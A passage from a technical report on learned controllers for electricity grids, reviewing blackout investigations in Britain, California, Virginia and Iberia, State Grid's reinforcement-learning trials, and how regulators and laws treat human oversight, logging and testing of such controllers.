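One of them, *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), is a training method for large populations of devices. Each device has its own neural network and acts only on local measurements, without communication. Training uses a detailed model of the local distribution network, so the devices learn together how their combined actions affect it. This addresses the fault described in the theory section, where each copy learns to clear most of an imbalance as if it were alone. The training alone does not prove that the finished controllers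 will respect the network's limits in conditions they were not trained on.

The other output is a learned controller that limits processor power in an AI data centre so that the site can help hold grid frequency steady. The data centre would then supply fast frequency response while also causing some of the swings that make it necessary. Such a controller needs the same tests for gain and delay as a battery, particularly if several large sites use copies of it.

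The programme has since moved away from grid control. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the skills that ARIA had meant to pay a specialised team to develop. ARIA redirected £18 million from that work to its mathematical tools. ARIA reports that it then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, while letting the existing projects run to completion. Dalrymple became a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its applications now start with cybersecurity, and ARIA hopes to reach other fields, including energy, as the tools mature.

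Dalrymple's preferred demonstration at the time of the interview was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids and other infrastructure. Such a firewall could stop an intruder from feeding a controller false measurements, but it would still pass on a faulty sensor's readings and would not stop a controller from over-reacting to accurate ones.

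## Incident investigations: automatic controls that disconnected too much

The incidents in this section all involved conventional automation, such as relays, inverters, turbine controls and backup power supplies that followed rules written by engineers. They are useful evidence because they happened on real grids, where thousands of devices can respond wrongly in the same way in the same second. Two also tested automatic load shedding, the last safeguard if the others fail.

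### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4.52pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Seventy-six seconds later, relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. National Grid ESO, which then operated Britain's transmission system, gave a timeline in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). Ofgem, the energy regulator, broadly confirmed the timeline in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

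| Seconds after the strike | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small generators on local networks disconnect | about 150 |
| 0.3 | Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 |
| about 1 | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station shuts down | 244 |
| about 1 | More small generators disconnect | about 350 |
| 25 | Reserves halt the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz | |
| 58 | First gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down | 210 |
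| 58 to 76 | More small generators disconnect at 49 Hz | about 200 |
| 76 | Frequency falls below 48.8 Hz and load shedding begins | |
| 85 | Staff shut down the second gas turbine | 187 |
| 282 | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | |

The lightning itself did little harm. Relays isolated the line within 74 milliseconds, voltage recovered, and the line was back in service after 20 seconds. The rest of the sequence resulted from how equipment elsewhere responded to the brief dip in voltage.

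Hornsea was producing 799 MW. Its onshore controls handled the dip as intended, but the turbine controllers reacted incorrectly. Ørsted, which operates the wind farm, traced this to an electrical resonance with too little damping. Power swung widely, the local voltage dropped and the turbines shut themselves down. The wind farm lost most of its output in about a tenth of a second.

Ørsted had nearly found the fault beforehand. Simulations with the turbine manufacturer had shown problems with voltage control at the wind farm's planned full output of 1,200 MW, but not at 800 MW. On the day, a transformer and one of the wind farm's own transmission circuits were out of service, which weakened its internal network. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes before the lightning, without shutting anything down. Ørsted installed a software update on 10 August, three days earlier than planned.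 Tests on unfamiliar layouts should find this kind of fault, but Ofgem found that ESO had relied heavily on the wind farm's own statement that it met the technical rules.

Three sensors measure the speed of the steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station. Their readings disagreed by more than the control system allowed, so it stopped the turbine. Steam then bypassed the turbine, and the pressure rose until one gas turbine shut down automatically and staff stopped the other. The station's owner, RWE, had not established why the sensors disagreed. Ofgem's preliminary view was that the lightning fault caused the disagreement.

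### The small generators that disconnected together

Small generators have relays that disconnect them if a fault isolates their part of the network, because a generator that kept running could energize a line that repair crews believe is dead. These relays cannot detect isolation directly, so they respond to signs of it. Some respond to a sudden shift in the voltage waveform, which the lightning fault also produced. Others respond to a fast change in frequency, and the older ones disconnect at 0.125 Hz per second. On the example grid of the first section, a sudden loss of 600 MW would cause that rate of change.

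ESO knew about this threshold and had limited a group of power stations in the north of England to 969 MW so that losing the whole group would not reach it. It also held enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW, as the security standard required. A loss much above 1,000 MW would therefore exceed the reserve and trigger further disconnections. The first three losses in the table totalled 1,131 MW, and the relays then removed about another 350 MW from a grid already short of power. A relay of this kind does nothing at 0.12 Hz per second and disconnects its generator completely at 0.13, so thousands of relays with the same setting act like one very steep controller.

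By the time frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz, ESO had used all its automatic reserves, including 472 MW of batteries. Providers required to respond within ten seconds had delivered 17% less than they should have. Ofgem does not think that full delivery would have prevented the load shedding, given how much generation had been lost.

When the first gas turbine shut down, frequency fell again, and at 49 Hz another group of small generators disconnected. Since 2010, the rules had allowed generators above 5 MW to stay connected down to 47 Hz, but Ofgem suspects that some owners never changed the setting. It estimates that small generators accounted for 1,300 to 1,500 MW of losses over the whole event, possibly more than the large power stations lost. The figure is uncertain because most network companies recorded the output of these generators only every half hour.

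On the lines into St Pancras and King's Cross, 29 trains also shut themselves down when frequency fell below 49 Hz. The rail standard gives 47 Hz as the lower operating limit but requires normal operation only between 49 and 51 Hz. Trains are permitted to disconnect outside that range, and their settings seem to have made them do so even though the standard didn't require it. Drivers could restart some trains, but 22 needed a technician. The grid was back at 50 Hz within five minutes, but the stranded trains caused hours of disruption.

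### How automatic load shedding works

Load-shedding relays measure only local frequency, not the whole grid's power shortfall, so designers divide the load into blocks that the relays disconnect in stages as frequency falls. In England and Wales, the first stage operates at 48.8 Hz and should disconnect 5% of winter peak demand. Later stages disconnect blocks of 5%, 7.5% or 10% of that peak, up to a total of 60%. If the first block is enough, frequency stops falling and the other blocks stay connected.

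The time delay matters as much as the size of the blocks. Suppose the example grid has used all its reserves and is still 1,000 MW short. Its first two stages, at 48.8 and 48.7 Hz, each disconnect 1,000 MW, and each relay and its breaker together take 0.3 seconds to act. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, frequency falls at 0.21 Hz per second and is at 48.74 Hz when the first block disconnects. Supply then matches demand, and frequency stays above the second stage's threshold of 48.7 Hz.

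If the inertia constant is only 2 seconds, frequency falls twice as fast and reaches 48.675 Hz before the first block disconnects. That is below the second threshold, so the second block disconnects as well. The grid now has a surplus of 1,000 MW, and frequency rises at 0.42 Hz per second. With the same settings, the scheme has cut off twice as many customers as necessary. If frequency then rises far enough for generators to disconnect, the grid is short of power again.

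Shedding too little can be worse. If the example grid were 5,000 MW short, frequency would fall from 48.8 to 47 Hz in about 1.7 seconds. Many generators may disconnect at 47 Hz, so the stages have to remove enough load before then. A designer could make the relays faster, but a relay that acts instantly may disconnect customers because of a momentary measurement error.

### How well the British scheme worked

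After the first stage of load shedding on 9 August, frequency rose back above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds, and ESO did not need a second stage. UKERC's academic commentary *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* suggests that load shedding could be credited with saving the system from complete collapse. Network companies reconnected all customers within 45 minutes.

The margin was smaller than that outcome suggests. Ofgem reports that 892 MW of demand was disconnected and ESO reports 931 MW, but the load on the transmission system fell by only about 350 MW. Ofgem infers that roughly 550 MW of small generators stopped at the same moment. Nine seconds later, the loss of the second gas turbine removed 187 MW of supply, offsetting more than half of that relief, although ESO was already bringing other plants into service.

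Ofgem could not fully explain the missing 550 MW but identified two possible reasons. Some generators may have had manufacturers' settings, hidden from their owners, that cut their output when frequency fell. The relays also disconnect whole local circuits, including any generators on them. If homes on a circuit use 10 MW and solar panels there produce 6 MW, disconnecting the circuit reduces demand on the grid by only 4 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting the circuit makes the shortage 2 MW worse.

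Some of the disconnected circuits contained batteries or generators that were supplying emergency reserve, so disconnecting them also removed some of that reserve. Some relays did not operate because frequency had only just reached their setting and the rules allow a small error. On average, network companies disconnected about 4% of demand instead of 5%. One company in Scotland disconnected 22 MW by mistake because of a wrong setting. Two networks in the south-east of England reconnected customers before ESO told them to, which could have pushed frequency down again.

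The relays also disconnect every customer on a circuit together. They cut off Newcastle airport, two hospitals and some water pumping stations. A learned load-shedding controller might select circuits better, but it would need the data on small generators that the British network companies lacked. It would have had time to compute, because frequency took 18 seconds to fall from 49.2 to 48.8 Hz.

Ørsted then stabilised the turbines with new software. Its wind farm company and RWE each paid £4.5 million into a fund for energy consumers, and the two networks that reconnected early paid £1.5 million between them. The train operator arranged a software update to let its trains reset themselves. Ofgem called for a fundamental review of load shedding and asked the industry to reconsider the timetable and scope of an existing programme to change the relays on small generators. That programme raises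 the relays' frequency setting from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second, a rate the example grid would reach only after a sudden loss of 4,800 MW.

### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

Unlike the British relays, which measured frequency correctly but responded to it wrongly, solar inverters in southern California miscalculated the frequency on 16 August 2016. The Blue Cut wildfire was causing repeated faults on high-voltage lines, and after one fault nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped. NERC's 2017 investigation found that about 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that had calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnected at once. The grid's actual frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz.

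An inverter calculates frequency from the timing of the voltage waveform. At 60 Hz, each cycle lasts 16.67 milliseconds. If a fault shifts the waveform so that one cycle appears to last a millisecond longer, a calculation based on that cycle alone gives 56.6 Hz. Averaged over ten cycles, the same shift gives 59.6 Hz. A device that measures frequency over a shorter time is therefore more prone to error during a fault.

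The manufacturer made the inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, which is long enough for a false reading to pass. This works for a device that can only disconnect or stay connected, but a battery that has to support frequency within half a second cannot wait that long. If its controller responded to the false 56.6 Hz reading at 5,000 MW per hertz, it would request 17,000 MW, and only the battery's power limit would cap the response. Averaging the reading over a few cycles reduces the error but adds a delay, which lowers the maximum gain at which the control loop stays stable.

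Most of the other lost solar generation came from inverters that stayed connected but stopped supplying current while the voltage was low. NERC also found that many owners had misunderstood its ride-through standard, which required generators to stay connected within a set range of voltages and frequencies. Many generators were set to disconnect as soon as the voltage or frequency left that range, which the standard permitted but did not require. The British trains had the same fault three years later.

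Ride-through rules normally set how long a generator must tolerate a disturbance of a given depth, with longer times for shallower dips. They can also cover what it must do afterwards. In Britain, a large generator must stay connected through a fault on the transmission system and recover to at least 90% of its output within half a second, which Hornsea failed to do. After further losses of solar generation in the United States, NERC wrote a stricter standard for inverter-based plants, PRC-029-1, which federal regulators approved in 2025. It requires the plants themselves to ride through disturbances, whereas the earlier standard covered their protection settings.

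### Data centres in Virginia

Large consumers have mostly had no such obligation. The July 2024 loss of about 1,500 MW of demand, described in the first section, happened in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. According to NERC's review, it began with a fault on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt renewed the fault, so the area had six voltage dips in less than 90 seconds.

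A data centre can ride through one such dip on batteries. Many of these sites, however, had controls that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the site to its own backup supply until somebody reconnected it by hand. This rule is sensible for one building, since repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply. But neighbouring sites had the same rule and counted the same dips, so they disconnected from the grid at the same time.

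The loss of so much demand then raised voltage in the area, and operators had to bring it down. Frequency hardly changed because the grid was so large. On the example grid, losing 1,500 MW of demand would make frequency rise at 0.31 Hz per second at first, then settle 0.1 Hz too high even if every plant took part in droop control.

Shamseldein and colleagues explain why backup batteries do not guarantee that a site's demand on the grid will ride through a fault. The computers may keep running while the cooling equipment fails, or the parts of the power supply may not coordinate. Some of these responses come several seconds after the fault. A temporary fall in demand can help the grid while voltage is very low, but it becomes dangerous afterwards if sites stay off, return too slowly or all return at once without control.

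A ride-through rule for data centres therefore has to cover their return as well as their disconnection. If 1,500 MW came back in one second on the example grid, the shortage would be as abrupt as the original surplus, and generators that had reduced their output would have to raise it again. Spread evenly over ten minutes, the same return would add 150 MW a minute. NERC published a non-binding guideline on the risks of large loads in May 2026. Shamseldein and colleagues say the industry is increasingly considering ride-through requirements for large loads.

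If a data centre has already switched to its own generators, disconnecting its circuit does not reduce demand on the grid. A load-shedding scheme that counts the data centre's demand towards its 5% will then shed too little, much as the British scheme did.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12.33pm on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. Automatic load shedding operated but failed to save either grid. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes a cascade in which rising voltage caused generators to disconnect and each disconnection raised the voltage further, and it identifies no single cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the blackout the first in continental Europe to result from such a cascade.

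Voltage can rise when a line carries less power. A high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is live, and it absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current through it. Suppose a line produces 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 80 when heavily loaded, leaving a surplus of 20. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 20 and the surplus grows to 80. This surplus raises the voltage unless something else absorbs it.

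Earlier that day, operators had dealt with oscillations between Spain and the rest of Europe. Their measures worked but also reduced the flow on lines, which raised voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Spain had coils called shunt reactors to lower voltage. Operators had disconnected some of them while the oscillations were pulling voltage down, and could reconnect them only by hand. At 12.32pm about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

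Generators could have absorbed more reactive power, but many were not controlling voltage at all. Spanish renewable plants generally ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a fixed ratio to their output regardless of voltage. If a solar plant producing 500 MW absorbs 100 megavars, cutting its output to 250 MW also cuts its absorption to 50 megavars, and voltage rises. Some plants had no ramp limit, and ENTSO-E compares the speed of their changes with the switching of network equipment. Conventional power stations were required to control voltage, but the rules set no response time, and some stations did not supply what the rules required.

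Spain left little room for error by allowing voltage on its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV. Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spain's limit was only 5 kV below 1.1 times the rated value, and according to ENTSO-E's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2026), voltage in Spain was above that level for 16 seconds.

The cascade began at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and one second later 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Disconnecting at high voltage protects a generator's equipment, but here it removed generators that were helping to hold the voltage down. Small household solar systems also disconnected, so homes drew more power from the grid.

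### Why load shedding could not stop it

The three groups of disconnections totaled 2,010 MW, close to Britain's loss in 2019. Britain recovered after disconnecting about 4% of its demand. Spain had a total blackout, even though its demand was similar to Britain's and it had the support of the whole European grid. The outcomes differed because of what the relays measured and how their action affected voltage.

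Load-shedding relays act on low frequency, but for the first 20 seconds the problem in Spain was high voltage, and the links to France kept frequency close to the European value. The relays had no low frequency to respond to until about 12:33:19, when the cascade was well under way. Iberia was by then losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. According to Power Magazine, a direct-current link to France kept carrying a constant amount of power until 12:33:24, when it was also lost.

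Disconnecting customers also pushes high voltage higher. It reduces the flow on lines, which then absorb less reactive power, and it removes the reactive power that customers' motors were absorbing. In the line example above, shedding enough load to halve the current would quadruple the reactive power surplus. The relays correctly detected that Iberia was short of power, and shedding load would have been reasonable on a grid with normal voltage, but here it worsened the high voltage that was causing the shortage. The harm done by the shedding is hard to separate from that done by the generator losses in the same few seconds.

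Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, similarly reports that the transmission grid's defence systems operated as planned but could not contain an event of this kind. It had an interest in that conclusion because others were questioning its management of voltage. However, the ENTSO-E panel, led by experts from operators that the blackout did not affect, agreed with it about load shedding.

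UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects claims that renewable energy or low inertia caused the blackout. The panel's findings support a narrower criticism, that the controls at renewable plants ignored voltage. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency at the end but would not have absorbed any reactive power.

ENTSO-E recommends that more generators control voltage dynamically, that owners correct their protection settings, and that load-shedding plans account for fast changes in voltage. Spain's energy regulator had already approved rules in June 2025 that let renewable plants control voltage continuously. A relay could also connect reactors automatically within a fraction of a second when voltage is high, a task Spanish operators had to do by hand.

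The blackout also exposes a gap in the evidence on learned frequency control. Many of the simulators described earlier hold every voltage constant, so a controller trained in one has had no training on a cascade like this. Discharging batteries as frequency fell would be the correct response to the only problem it was trained on, but it might also reduce the flow on some lines and raise their voltage.

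### Can existing protection contain a sudden change in load?

An over-reacting battery fleet affects the rest of the grid like a sudden change in demand. If a fleet that should discharge 1,000 MW charges at 1,000 MW by mistake, the grid has 2,000 MW less than expected, about as much as Britain lost before load shedding began. Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem, in which an intruder who controlled many internet-connected appliances could switch them all at once.

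An earlier study had concluded that such switching could cause large blackouts. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, presented at USENIX Security in 2019, Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick tested that conclusion on a detailed model of a large North American grid, including its protection systems. They found that existing protection contained most of the harm. Some sudden changes led to controlled load shedding or split the grid into separate parts, but a complete blackout was very difficult to cause.

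The result is encouraging for learned controllers because the same relays would respond whether an intruder or a fleet's own mistake caused the disturbance. However, it comes from a simulation, and a "contained" disturbance can still leave many customers without power. The result also depends on protection working roughly as modelled. In Britain, the first stage delivered well under half of its expected relief, and in Spain, the relays worked as designed but were not designed for the problem that occurred.

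Load shedding also works poorly against a controller that keeps oscillating, because the relays disconnect customers when frequency is low but do not reconnect them when it is high. Suppose a faulty fleet swings the grid between a shortage and a surplus of 2,000 MW. During the first shortage, relays disconnect 1,000 MW of customers. When the fleet swings back, the surplus is 3,000 MW, and generators may disconnect because frequency is too high. The grid instead needs a relay that disconnects the fleet and does not depend on the fleet's software or sensors.

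## Surveys, audits and rules: how much authority learned controllers have

A learned controller can over-react only with equipment its operators let it command. Most grid companies that use machine learning have a person decide whether to act on the software's output. The best-documented exceptions are in China, where State Grid, the country's largest grid company, has tried learned controllers in its control rooms since 2019. Almost all the published results come from State Grid or from researchers who worked with it. In the United States, state regulators did not begin asking utilities what their AI does until 2026.

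### Mostly forecasts and advice

The International Energy Agency has surveyed grid operators about their use of AI. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 70% said they used it for asset management and planning, 54% for developing the grid, and only 23% in daily operations. The paper's example of daily use is load forecasting, which does not itself control equipment, so the share of operators with a learned controller acting on equipment is probably well below 23%. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises.

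Accounts from individual operators are consistent with this. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes software that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. Six system operators, including those of Texas, Britain and Australia, shared their experiences in September 2024, and ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) reports that most were still exploring the technology. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a working group on AI in network control from 2022 to 2024. It hoped AI could ease problems such as data overload and the mental load on operators, which call for an adviser more than a controller.

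NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, included an industry survey in its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations. NERC's position was that operators should make the final decisions.

Researchers who want learned controllers on real grids also think much work remains. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), which includes tests on a model of the New England grid, calls practical deployment "nascent". It lists incomplete data and unreliable performance during disturbances among the obstacles.

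### Grid Mind and the Jiangsu control room

The best-known attempt to deploy a learned controller began with a simulation. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presented Grid Mind, a program that learned to choose voltage set-points for generators. The team, at State Grid's research company in California, tested the program on a 14-bus network in tens of thousands of scenarios, with promising results.

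*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that the program had learned two sets of set-points that between them worked for every scenario. Because two fixed sets were enough to pass, the test is poor evidence of how a controller responds to change, despite the number of scenarios.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the next version, which the team installed in a real control room at State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. Every five minutes, the software read a snapshot of the 45 substations and about 100 lines in the high-voltage grid around the city of Zhangjiagang. It then chose voltage set-points for 12 generators in five power stations. The aim was to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times their rated value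 and lines within their limits, while cutting the power lost in the lines by at least 0.5%.

The researchers collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. They report that the software found valid controls for 99.41% of them and cut losses by an average of 3.6%. Voltage was outside the permitted range in 1,019 snapshots. The software fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five.

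These results come from the developers' calculations. For each snapshot, a program calculated where voltages would settle if the generators followed the chosen set-points. A pilot that would let the software act directly on the grid, by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone, was still under way when the paper appeared. The paper's phrase "deployed in the control center" therefore does not establish that the software was commanding generators.

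The test data are also weak. The researchers appear to have made two extra copies of each snapshot, shuffled everything together and then set aside 20% for testing. If so, about 96% of the test snapshots had an identical copy in the training data. Roughly 40% of the snapshots are also missing, since one every five minutes for six weeks would make about 12,000. The paper mentions data quality as a difficulty but does not explain the gap.

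Little in the design limited the size of a correction. The paper's example range for the set-points, 0.9 to 1.1, is wider than the range in which voltages had to stay. The reward included no penalty for large set-point changes, but it did favor lower losses. Raising the voltage reduces losses because the same power then needs less current. A 2% rise in voltage cuts losses by about 4%, close to the average saving that Diao and colleagues report. Some of that saving may have come from higher voltages, but they don't report how close the voltages ended up to the upper limit. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed the danger of running a grid with little room above its normal voltage.

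The software also kept changing. It performed badly on its first 150 snapshots, equal to more than 12 hours of operation, though this did no harm in a simulator. After that, the researchers updated it twice a week, so a version that an engineer had tested might no longer be in use a few days later.

### Later trials in East China

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar system in a provincial control centre in East China. One of its authors worked for State Grid's Zhejiang company. For voltage control, the researchers trained the software on about 6,000 snapshots and tested it on about 3,000 others. It corrected every voltage violation in at most two rounds of adjustment. A version also designed to reduce losses cut them by about 1%, well below the Jiangsu figure.

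A second program adjusted the output of 150 generators to keep five busy transmission corridors below 90% of their limits. It needed at most three rounds.

The paper is unusually specific about restraints. The reward for line-flow control penalises the total amount of adjustment. Generators could change output by at most 5%, or 8% in a wider test that covered all the province's high-voltage lines. A power-flow calculation was to check each command against the latest state of the grid before it took effect. Conventional automatic voltage control and automatic generation control (AGC) also kept running beneath the learned controller.

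Each of these restraints has a gap. A cap on each generator's change doesn't limit their combined change, so if 150 generators each producing 200 MW cut output by 5%, the grid loses 1,500 MW. An ordinary power-flow calculation could miss the problem because it assigns any shortage to a reference generator and does not compute frequency. The conventional controls are a backup, but they can also correct a deviation that the learned layer is already correcting.

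The paper claims better performance than existing approaches but gives no comparative figures. It describes the case studies as taking place in a real control centre, but also as tests on a model of the East China grid with real operating data. Outsiders cannot check the paper's claims because State Grid's operating data are confidential. The paper also recommends retraining the controller daily, which worsens the problem of a changing controller.

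The clearest account of a learned controller commanding equipment comes from Xinchang County, Zhejiang, where solar output surged on 12 June 2026 and power began to flow backwards out of the local network. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), a dispatch program trained by reinforcement learning issued commands to stop hydropower units and changed how two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines were operating, after which the backward flow stopped.

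The only source is a report by China's state news agency, relaying the company's account. The report describes the response as instant and automatic, so probably nobody approved the individual commands, but it gives no limits on what the program may do. It also omits the figures needed to tell a proportionate correction from an over-reaction. If 10 MW was flowing backwards, stopping either 10 MW or 40 MW of hydropower would have ended the flow. State Grid reports that local use of renewable energy rose by about 32% in a year, but new equipment or different weather could account for part of that. State Grid plans to use the system more widely in the province.

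There is less evidence on batteries, where the closest equivalent to a learned controller is trading software. A legal briefing for power generators (Mondaq, 2026) lists bidding into electricity markets among their uses of AI. Bidding software controls a battery indirectly, because the battery has to deliver once the market accepts its bid. The briefing warns that generators with similar AI models could be accused of collusion even if they never meant to coordinate. Similar models could also make their batteries charge and discharge together, like the simulated Belgian fleet.

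As far as published accounts show, none of the Chinese controllers disconnects customers or responds to frequency within a second, so they provide almost no field evidence on the two uses where over-reaction would do the most damage.

### What regulators have asked

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI every six months. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls the order an audit, but so far it only requires reports. The first are due by mid-November, so there are no findings yet. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), regulators already know that utilities use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers, among other uses. An official at the state's Department of Public Service called the possible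 failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure a new category of risk. The commission will use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

Arizona's regulator had already opened an inquiry, asking electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. It expected to hold a workshop in October 2026. As Mondaq describes them, the questions do not cover real-time control. The briefing calls Arizona the only state formally examining the subject, but that describes the situation in August, before New York acted.

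Connecticut may follow. In October 2026 its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator to review how utilities use AI. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that they cited statements by two energy companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI tools. They want details of each AI system and how much human oversight it has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The question about oversight is the most useful one here, but even a full answer might not reveal how large a mistake the software could make. To find that out, a regulator would need to ask which equipment each system can control without approval, how much and how quickly it can adjust that equipment, and who can stop it.

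An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not work out after the fact what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement rather than a survey result, and the article is mainly about forecasting and maintenance. If the expert is right, investigators of a future blackout would face a worse version of the problem in Britain in 2019, when half-hourly records were too coarse to show what small generators had done.

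Recording a controller's measurements and commands takes little storage. Twenty measurements, ten times a second, at eight bytes each come to about 140 megabytes a day. Engineers also need accurate timestamps and a copy of every version of the neural network, particularly if it is retrained every week. With these they can rerun the event, changing one measurement at a time to see which one produced the command. That won't fully explain why the network learned such a response, but it would show whether a false reading or an excessive gain caused the command.

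### Can a person approve each action?

Human approval is difficult even when a controller recommends an action only every five minutes, as in Jiangsu. That interval produces 288 recommendations a day. If 99.41% of them are valid, an operator has to find the one or two bad ones among more than 280 good ones, and people tend to stop checking advice that is nearly always right. An automatic power-flow check applies the same test to every recommendation, so it is a better first defence, and the operator can handle problems that the calculation leaves out.

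At shorter timescales, approval fails because operators have too little time to give it. If nothing responded to a 1,000 MW shortage on the example grid of the first section, frequency would fall from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, the first British load-shedding threshold, in just under six seconds. Requiring an operator to approve each command of a fast battery or load-shedding controller would in practice forbid its use.

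NERC's more recent warnings about data centres concern the same limit on how fast people can react. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on large computing loads. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), from one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, explains that NERC had seen large drops in load and significant oscillations within seconds, with little or no time to respond in real time. The alert sets out seven actions that grid companies must take. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes NERC's voluntary guideline from the same month, which raises the same concern. The alert and the guideline deal with the loads and not with learned controllers, but if operators cannot react to such a swing in time, they cannot vet a controller's reaction to it either.

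Whether a person can stop a faulty controller in time to help depends on the kind of error. If a battery fleet wrongly adds a steady 1,000 MW to the example grid and every plant takes part in droop control, frequency settles about 0.07 Hz too high, and an operator has minutes to find the cause. The operator would not have minutes if the error caused a growing oscillation, like the one with a gain of 2.5 in the theory section.

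Stopping the fleet can cause a disturbance, just as an abrupt handover to a backup controller can. For a steady error, a better stop button would freeze the fleet's output and then reduce it over a minute or so while other plants take over. For an oscillation, the fleet must be disconnected quickly, by a separate relay. The relay could disconnect a battery whose output reverses several times in ten seconds, but this might disconnect all the batteries together, as happened with the data centres in Virginia, which followed a similar counting rule. To prevent that, the relays could have different settings at different sites, or a central controller could disconnect the fleet in blocks.

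Operators can set limits on a fast controller, but they cannot approve each of its actions. They can decide in the afternoon whether the controller may run that evening, how much power it may command and at what level of inertia it must hand over to conventional control. If NERC's position means that operators must approve every action, it rules out learned frequency control. If it means that they must set the limits, how well those limits protect the grid depends largely on whether someone has tested the controller right up to them.

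### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as "high-risk" if companies intend to use it as a safety component in supplying electricity. The duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved them to 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

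Which grid controllers count as safety components is unclear. The Act's recitals, as adopted in 2024, describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. Learned load shedding seems to qualify. A learned version of AGC might not, because a grid can't function without balancing supply and demand, but it would be odd for the more essential controller to escape the stricter rules. The Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which suggests that learned AGC would qualify. Mondaq advises generators with European business to assess whether their systems do.

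The United States has no equivalent federal law covering AI in the power sector. President Trump revoked an earlier executive order on AI risks in January 2025. A June 2026 order deals with cyber-defence tools and AI-enabled threats to infrastructure.

The closest official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with partner agencies from several countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI in any industry.

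NERC's reliability standards bind the companies that own and run the North American bulk grid, whatever technology they use. Some require specific results, such as how closely each area must balance supply and demand. Mondaq says it is unclear whether regulators would treat a violation caused by a learned controller like a human mistake, but notes that unintentional violations can also bring substantial penalties. Other standards cover cybersecurity, including who can access a control system and how companies manage changes to it.

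| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | CISA and partners | NERC cybersecurity standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |
| Testing | Against measures and thresholds set in advance | Thorough testing before use | At the most critical sites, tests that a change has not weakened security |
| Override | A person must be able to stop the system in a safe state | Human oversight and a fail-safe fallback | Nothing specific to AI |
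| Logging | Automatic records of events | Monitoring of the system's behaviour | Security events, such as logins |

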